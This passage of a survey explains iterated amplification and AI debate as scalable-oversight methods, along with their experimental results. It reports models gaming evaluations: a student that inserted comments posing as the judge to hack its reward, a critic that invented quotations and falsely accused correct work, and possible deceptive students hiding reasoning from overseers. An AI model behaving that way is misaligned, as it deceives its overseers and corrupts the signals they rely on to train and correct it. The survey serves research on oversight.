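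Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the method for a person H and a student X. It alternates between two steps:

- Amplification: H receives a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, and uses their replies to answer the original question. The combination of H and the copies is written Amplify^H(X).
- Distillation: X trains to give the combination's answer straight from the question, without asking any subquestions.

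The improved X then helps H with harder questions, so each version of the student learns from a team made up of H and the version before it:

$$X_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}^H(X_t)\big)$$

The supervisor here includes the student, unlike in ordinary distillation, and gets its extra ability from the work of many copies of the student. The newly trained X will normally be slightly worse than this supervisor, but it can be better than H working alone. It also makes the next supervisor stronger.

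### One question over two rounds

One task in the 2018 experiments shows how this works. A permutation σ moves each item in a set to a new position. Suppose it sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. H can look up any single move, and the question is where item 1 ends up after four moves, written σ⁴(1).

In the first round, X is untrained, so its replies are useless. H can still answer two-move questions by looking up one move and then the next, which gives σ²(1) = 2 and σ²(2) = 5. X trains on answers like these until it can answer two-move questions immediately.

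In the second round, H splits the four moves into two pairs. One copy of X returns 2 for σ²(1), another returns 5 for σ²(2), and H answers 5. X then trains on the question σ⁴(1) with the answer 5, without the steps in between. For nine moves, H would ask for four moves twice and look up the last one. Each round doubles or slightly more than doubles the number of moves X can handle, so five rounds are enough for 63 moves, although H never follows more than three.

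X can solve the problem differently from H. For example, it might learn that these five items form a loop, so nine moves end in the same place as four. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

### The 2018 experiments

The actual training has no separate rounds. Four processes run at the same time:

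1. H answers some of the questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and H's final answer.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict what H would ask or answer next.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from process 3, by ordinary supervised learning.

The method therefore trains H′ to imitate H, and X to imitate the combination of H′ and X. H′ saves human effort because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning the whole task. But H′ has to keep training, because H reacts to X's replies and those change as X improves. To keep the process stable, Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions with a version of X whose parameters were a running average over about 1,000 training batches, instead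 of with the latest version.

Each question concerned a large set of facts, such as all the connections in a graph. H never saw the whole set but could look up individual facts. X had a six-layer encoder that turned the facts into an internal representation and a three-layer decoder that used this representation to answer questions. Many questions and subquestions could share one encoding, which made training about ten times faster.

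| Task | What X had to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
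| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a graph | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than these models. The comparison models needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the calls to H in the table. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because generating the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. Each answer took between three and ten calls to X and H′ to generate, and X trained on it about ten times.

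The main simplification was using a hand-coded algorithm as H. It always split questions correctly, and its lookups always returned the right fact. The experiments therefore don't test whether people can decompose real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, and they expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. The experiments do show that the training can be stable. The student didn't settle on answers that were consistent with each other but wrong, which could easily have happened because it learned from copies of itself and never saw a correct answer to the harder questions.

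The shortest-path task also shows that H doesn't always have to ask X a smaller question. To find the first step from one point to another, H asks X that same question, gets a second suggestion from X or from a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. H and X together only need to do slightly better than X alone.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Game-playing programs were already using a similar loop. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. A slow "expert" searches through possible moves, and a neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate the moves it chooses. The network then guides the next search, so the expert improves too. AlphaZero used the same approach for chess, Go and shogi. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as improving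 the network's policy by several steps at once, after which the network learns to reproduce the improved policy. Training this way can be fast. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), AlphaGo Zero needed only 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and that earlier version had trained for months.

In these programs, the rules of the game determine who won, and the search optimises for winning. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. Its only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the replies. This makes it usable on tasks that nobody can score, but nothing outside the loop will correct a mistake in H's approach.

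Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a 2018 exchange with Christiano, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organization, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky imagines a network that chooses somewhat better Go moves if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to predict the first one's state after 100 steps, runs the first network from that predicted state for another 200 steps, and repeats. If the original network's moves stop improving after a certain number of steps, so does the whole process, because it never uses the results of games. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

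### Imitation or approval

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes two ways the student can learn from the amplified supervisor. In imitative amplification, the student learns to give the answer the amplified supervisor would give. In approval-based amplification, the student proposes an answer, the amplified supervisor rates it, and the student learns to get high ratings. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018, but suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified supervisor. Recursive reward modelling also trains a student on the judgements of a supervisor who has AI help.

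Hubinger prefers imitation on safety grounds because its ideal result is easier to analyse. With unlimited data, training and model size, X would converge to what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is a person who can consult other people, who can consult further people, and so on. Everyone in this tree is human, so it's at least possible to reason about what instructions they should follow. In the ideal result of approval-based amplification, every person is instead consulting a model that maximises the approval of the people and models below it. Any of these models might game its ratings. (The two methods coincide if H writes an answer before seeing X's and then rates X only on how close it came.)

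Either approval or imitation could produce the more capable model. Training on approval could reward good ideas that no tree of people would have produced, but it could also reward ideas that only sound good. Imitation would fall short if solving a problem took an insight that people cannot break down into steps.

Imitation also works poorly when the amplified supervisor can do things the student cannot represent. For example, suppose the amplified supervisor multiplies two ten-digit numbers by splitting up the work, and always gets the exact product. X has to answer in one go, and can only work out the length of the product and its first few digits. The most useful reply X could give would be "about 4 × 10¹⁹". But the amplified supervisor never gives rounded answers, so any probability X assigns to one increases X's loss. X will learn to write a full-length number and guess most of the digits.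 In the next round, H will receive these numbers as replies, with nothing to show which digits are guesses.

This is the blocks problem from *Against mimicry*, and amplification makes it hard to avoid. A tree with 63 people does 63 people's work, while X has to fit that work into a single pass or find a shortcut to the same answer. Rating the answers would help, because H could score the rounded answer higher than a made-up one. H could also give only answers that X can learn, as in Christiano's proposal for meeting halfway, but that would limit the progress each round can make.

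### Whether people can split up the work

Christiano and colleagues illustrate decomposition with the task of comparing two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost then splits into questions about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and so on. When combining the replies, H also makes value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and X is supposed to learn these along with the facts.

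They argue that this is easier than organising a team of people. The copies of X have no careers or office politics, and can work one after another if a task cannot be done in parallel. The collaboration can also be very inefficient and still be useful, because X has something to learn from even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

Experiments with people have been less encouraging. In 2018 the non-profit Ought had programmers solve maths problems in relay, each working for ten minutes before handing their notes and code to someone new. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. Most participants had little practice and many of the chains were short, so better methods might have solved more. The relay also forced people to work in sequence, whereas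 amplification lets H ask for exactly what they need.

A later experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to a tree. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, supported by subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the rest, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. Across 49 claims, accuracy was as follows:

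| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. The researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. Two other rules scored 0.59 and 0.55. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

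Some of the failures came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. In other cases, the judges didn't notice that the evidence covered only part of the claim. Experts who had read the whole review built the arguments, so the experiment did not test whether people can decompose a question without seeing all the material.

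Language models can now carry out the steps, which makes decompositions much easier to test and revise. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people write a decomposition for a model to run, find the step where it goes wrong, improve that step and try again. The best decomposition for one type of question about research papers also did best on a different set of questions. But the paper notes that nearly all decompositions in earlier work, and to some extent its own, were fairly simple, even those with hundreds of model calls. Designing a good procedure for one type of question is also easier than H's task of splitting up whatever question comes next.

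### How errors add up

Suppose H splits every question in two, the two halves are split again, and so on for six levels. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 nodes. If each node does its own part correctly 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the final answer, then the answer is correct with probability

$$0.99^{63} \approx 0.53$$

Distillation doesn't automatically fix this. Let p_d be the accuracy of answers to questions that need d levels. If X copies the combination's accuracy at each level, then

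$$p_{d+1} = 0.99\,p_d^2$$

Accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, 93%, 86%, 73% and finally 53%, exactly as in the full tree, because X's mistakes at one level become wrong replies to H at the next.

The calculation is pessimistic in two ways. Many mistakes don't make the final answer wrong. For example, a poor estimate of one maintenance cost probably won't change which transit system is better. Random errors can also average out during distillation, as they did in the chess models trained on weak players' games, so that few errors carry over to the next level. Something like this probably happened in the 2018 experiments, where the combination was only slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X learned the tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers.

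Repeating the work is another way to remove random errors. Running each node three times and taking the majority answer would raise each node's success rate from 99% to 99.97%, and the whole tree's to 98%. But all of these remedies work only if the errors are random. If H always forgets to ask about maintenance, every copy of H′ will learn the same omission, and neither repetition nor averaging will correct it. Copies of the same student are also likely to misunderstand the same question in the same way.

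Errors can also grow as they pass from one step to the next. Suppose each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.01. If errors pass through unchanged, the total is 0.20. If each step enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is 0.57, and if each step shrinks it by 10%, the total is 0.09. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) reports that test error in small fine-tuned language models can grow faster than linearly with the number of reasoning steps, in some cases exponentially. It proposes penalising the model during training for being too sensitive to small changes in earlier steps, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do.

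Splitting up a task can contain mistakes better than a single long chain of reasoning. As *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out, a model that finishes a subtask can return its answer and discard the reasoning behind it, so a mistake in that reasoning cannot confuse the work on other subtasks. If the answer itself is wrong, however, it is still passed on to the rest of the task.

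### Whether the student keeps the supervisor's intent

Even if every answer is correct, the method is only safe if the combination and the student trained on it still do what H wants. Most of Yudkowsky's objections in the 2018 exchange concern this condition. He argued that a system made of well-intentioned parts need not be well-intentioned as a whole. For example, the person in John Searle's Chinese room follows written rules for replying in Chinese without understanding any of it, so even someone with good taste in food could not influence what the room orders from a restaurant.

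Yudkowsky's test case was a large number of assistants who each work for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimisation is a method of training neural networks, and inventing it requires a real understanding of calculus. He thought the assistants could invent it only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not affect the program's purpose.

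Christiano replied that systems become misaligned because something in them is optimising for the wrong thing. The aim is therefore to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could together end up running a harmful search, for instance by testing millions of proposals to find the one they would approve of most. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

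Yudkowsky was most interested in imitation, because an exact imitation of a person would have that person's intentions. Training a student to pass a test of its output doesn't guarantee that it will have those intentions. If the test is whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, the student might write one that solves the cube and also makes the computer's memory chips send out phone signals. Checking that a program does nothing besides its job is much harder than checking that it does the job.

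But he doubted that anyone could get an exact imitation. Beating Shusaku, a famous Go player, is easier than copying his moves so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, so a model able to imitate people perfectly would already be dangerously capable. An imperfect imitation might lose the guarantee. A copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but slightly less clever would probably be fine, but one that merely seemed human to a human judge could differ from a human in any way the judge couldn't detect.

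Christiano agreed with nearly all of this and said he did not expect perfect imitation either. His solution had two further parts. An amplified supervisor, smarter than the student and able to see partly how the student reached its answer, would look for harmful side effects. He would also use other techniques to find situations in which the student might behave badly, or to show that there were none. He said that if either part proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

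They also discussed how much human checks would slow the system down. One idea was to train a million predictors, hoping that at least one was honest, and consult a person wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated that a dishonest predictor could assign a bad message a probability of one in a million and lose very little by it. After a million checks, each requiring a person to think for a day, the odds against that predictor would have changed only by a factor of about 2.7. Christiano thought that better mathematics could greatly reduce the number of checks, but he agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and said that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be too much.

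Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real, but he considered them much more tractable than Yudkowsky did and thought that other approaches to alignment would run into most of them too. Neither argued that repeating amplification and distillation is safe without some way of inspecting the student.

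Hubinger's version adds that inspection each time the target of the imitation changes. H examines X with the help of the existing model and tools for studying X's internal workings. The overseer is then always at least as capable as the targets X has learned from. But X may still become stronger than those targets if it finds more efficient ways to do the same work, and a deceptive student might be able to hide its reasoning even from a stronger overseer. The 2018 experiments can't show whether a student would lose its supervisor's intentions, because a hand-coded algorithm for finding shortest paths has no intentions.

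### Distilling longer reasoning

Language models now often reason at length before they answer, and training on their output has become common. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how small models learn to reason by copying the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) finds that this takes surprisingly few examples and few changes to the model's parameters. This is ordinary distillation, since the larger model's abilities don't depend on the student. *SAGE-32B* (2026) also uses ordinary distillation, although its pipeline is called "Distillation and Amplification". Its student learns from five million records of a DeepSeek model using software tools, and from a supervisor's critiques of failed attempts.

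A closer relative is training a model on the results of its own longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests letting a model think for a long time, training a new version to give the final answer without the intermediate reasoning, and repeating the process with the new version. The AI company Deep Cogito says it trains its models this way. In its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), amplification uses methods such as longer reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses, and distillation trains the model on the result. The company applied this to Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that the resulting models outperformed the best open models of the same size on most standard benchmarks.

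Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. Training also included a signal for the reasoning itself, to discourage it from wandering. The model roughly matched the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning chains that were 60% shorter. Successful distillation should shorten reasoning in this way, because the model needs less search to get the same result. But the company did not publish a comparison with the same models trained on the same data without the loop, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from repeating the two steps.

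| Method | What makes the target better than the student | What defines a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Searching ahead with the student's help | The rules of the game |
| Iterated amplification | A person directing copies of the student | The person's way of splitting and combining questions |
| Distilling a larger reasoning model | The larger model's existing abilities | Whatever the larger model was trained on |
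| Deep Cogito's method | The student's own longer reasoning, checks and repeated samples | A program's check, or the model's own judgement |

Deep Cogito shares the 2018 proposal's central idea, that a model can learn from a slower and more capable use of itself, but its method has no person deciding how to divide a question and what to do with the replies. This hardly matters where a program can check the answers, as in much of maths and coding, and there the method is close to expert iteration. But Deep Cogito uses it in all domains and describes it as a training signal not limited by the overseer's intelligence. On a question that no program can check, longer reasoning and repeated samples can remove some of the model's random errors, but probably not its systematic ones. Much like Yudkowsky's Go network, the model then has only its own evaluations as a measure of whether it is improving.

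## Debate between strong models before a weaker judge

Nothing in iterated amplification rewards anyone for finding a mistake, such as a subquestion that H always forgets to ask. Debate adds an opponent that earns its reward by pointing such things out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on this game:

1. Two models, normally copies of the same student, receive a question.
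2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes the winner's behaviour more probable.

The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, the student can give just its opening answer. People don't have to judge every debate, since a reward model can learn to predict their decisions.

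In one of the paper's examples, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither model lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge can learn from it because each side has a reason to pick its strongest point.

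Debate relies on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a small rectangle in the photograph contains a green eye. The liar, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as a hypothesis to test, since it may hold only for some judges and subjects.

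### One small check for a large question

A debate can settle a question much too big for the judge if the debaters narrow their disagreement to something small. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. Alice has to divide the range in half and give a count for each part, and Bob then picks the half it disputes:

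| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge checks only that number, sees that it is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. The judge's only other task was to confirm that each pair of counts added up to the previous total. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 such splits are enough. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to dispute.

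The general result uses classes of computational problems. Let the judge be an algorithm H whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, H can answer only fairly easy questions, the class called P. If a model proposes solutions and H checks them, this extends to NP, which includes problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A debate asks whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further reply, and so on, until H decides for Alice:

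$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

where q is the question and the x's are the statements. If the number of turns can grow with the question in the same limited way, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. This includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that H carries out its check without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. Its value is in showing that a weak judge need not be what limits the student.

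### Self-play on a judgement

The judge of a debate gives the student no outputs to copy, unlike the supervisor in distillation or imitation learning. The student writes its own arguments and learns which ones win against an equally skilled opponent. The opponent improves along with the student, so the difficulty of the task roughly matches the student's ability throughout training. AlphaZero also learned Go through self-play, which Irving and colleagues describe as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge. A novice who can't evaluate professional moves can still count the score at the end of the game.

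A debater might persuade a person or a reward model of something false, whereas the rules of Go always give the correct score. Debate therefore optimises for the judge's approval and risks over-optimising it. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it gives a second model a reason to expose whatever would mislead the judge. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), debate would be safe if the side arguing for the correct answer had a strategy that earned the higher expected reward whatever its opponent did, and could compute that strategy with realistic resources. Self-play then pushes the student towards correct answers, provided training finds such strategies.

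A judge's existing beliefs could also decide the outcome. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no argument from Bob will change the judge's mind. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges or giving more weight to people who judge well.

### What judges gain from watching a debate

Most experiments test only whether debate makes a judge more accurate and do not train the debaters on the judge's decisions. The debaters need an advantage over the judge in either information or skill.

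In "AI safety via debate" (2018), the debaters' advantage over the judge was information. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was a network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it was 59.4% accurate with six. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the right answer won 88.9% of the time. This was harder than a single contest between two digits, because the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if any of them succeeded. The liar had to commit to a digit at the start of each game, and without that rule the right answer won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using language can lie about almost anything.

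Later experiments used stories from QuALITY that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The earliest of these used short debates and found no benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models did help weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the debaters finding the relevant passage, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

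*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) tested the gap in skill more directly, with maths, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate's advantage over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed, was smaller than when a story was hidden from the judge. Where the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Researchers often assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat because the consultant must then mislead the judge.

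Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its own solution, and in the debate condition a critic could agree or disagree with it. The weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

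| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone (%) | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7, 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7, 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5, 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5, 28.8 | +15.7 |

The second and third gains could be due to chance. A simpler prompt reduced the first to 7.3 points, which was still significant. A bigger lead in solving problems did not guarantee a bigger benefit: on code, debate helped with a lead of 8.5 points but not with a lead of 13.2. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Where debate failed,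 neither condition was met, and judges verified much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

Where debate helped, it mostly lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 points. This correction is the more valuable one if the labels are for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the student for it. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which suggests that a single critic might do as well as a full debate when nobody is training the debaters.

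*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examined the judge's prior beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants across the experiments were not experts. Each first chose between a true and a false statement, and the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a mistaken view of the general topic.

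Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups voted with weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the earlier suggestion of using several judges. But the people who saw a debate began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain only brought them up to chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% on two-option questions is also far too low for a reliable training signal.

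Model judges were more accurate before the debate and gained less from it. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the second change could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a debate, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The result for similar panels casts some doubt on the premise that truth has the advantage, though it concerns discussion among judges, not the debate itself.

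### How oversight scales with the gap

If debate works only when the judge is not too far behind, developers could use it in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, much as in bootstrapping. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this nested oversight in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and war games. They measured skill in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind scores on average about one point in eleven games.

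According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in Elo, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Ranking first among four games doesn't show that debate is reliable enough to use. Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but each added stage is another chance of failure. If each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed 66% of the time. One large step would be better if it succeeded more often than that, so the useful number of stages depends on how quickly success falls as the gap widens.

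### From better judgements to training

The easiest way to train a model on debates leaves the debaters themselves unchanged. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), strong models debate, and a weak supervisor uses the transcripts to produce better labels for a strong student. The student still learns by imitating those labels, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

Training the debaters to win is closer to the 2018 proposal, but it is harder to get right because the debaters also practise exploiting the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained models on QuALITY debates in 2024 and found that judges became more accurate. Their debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, though the original proposal requires no one to lie. In a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against its opponent added little. They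 approximated training by generating several critiques and keeping the best.

The strongest positive result so far is from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater.) The same student played two roles. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique of one. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If r is the share of votes for Alice, then

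$$\text{reward}_{\text{Alice}} = r, \qquad \text{reward}_{\text{Bob}} = 1 - r$$

This training did not use the correct answers. The researchers used them only to measure accuracy and to train a comparison model that estimates the ceiling.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with Bob, and the ceiling was 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap between training without Bob and the ceiling. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own score, which was 66.7%. By that measure, it was 0.56 without Bob and 0.76 with Bob.

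After the peak, Alice's reward without Bob kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments into its solutions that posed as someone else's, such as the judge's, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, these tricks did not become dominant, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

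For this to work, Bob had to learn alongside Alice. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The researchers also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because without a limit Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. They think players in debate training will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short limit also keeps Bob from fully explaining a subtle error.

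The reward explains much of Bob's behaviour. When Alice is right, Bob can gain only by persuading the judge that she is wrong. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Another experiment rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether or not Alice was right, and Bob learned very slowly. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained on that task alone, so the difficulty was convincing the judge. This is some evidence against the hope that the truth is naturally easier to argue for than a falsehood.

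Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused it of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate and brought Alice's accuracy close to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a critique but no rebuttal. This is compatible with the findings of Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters had not been trained to win and so had less to rebut.

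The debate reward also overcame a simple form of bad intent. Alice started with an instruction to give wrong answers but soon ignored it because correct solutions won more often. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

In a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), training raised accuracy in maths, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge increased. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the student, which could already solve most of them. Whether debate training reduces or increases exploitation may therefore depend on details such as task difficulty and critique length. Both studies used maths, where a right answer exists and a judge can try to derive it. A judge would find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one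 on a question of policy or taste.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could expose the false count of primes because it knew which half was wrong. Alice could instead support a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold, without either model knowing which one is false. Bob may then know that the conclusion is wrong but have only a 1% chance of picking the false subclaim for the judge to examine. The judge can't side with Bob whenever it suspects a hidden flaw, because that would let Bob defeat sound arguments too. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments.

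The 2018 theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* drops that assumption and guarantees that an honest debater can win with limited resources, but Alice then has to write out the whole argument in a form people can check. For a large software change, she would have to document why every part works, and much of debate's appeal was that nobody would have to do this.

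Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and change the roles:

1. Alice, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge.

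Alice now has to find an error in Bob's estimates, so Bob wins if neither of them can locate the flaw. In the example, Bob gives each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 0.99, which implies that one of them is probably false. That is enough to reject the conclusion. Alice knows no better than Bob which one it is, so challenging an estimate is like betting at fair odds, and she can't expect to come out ahead.

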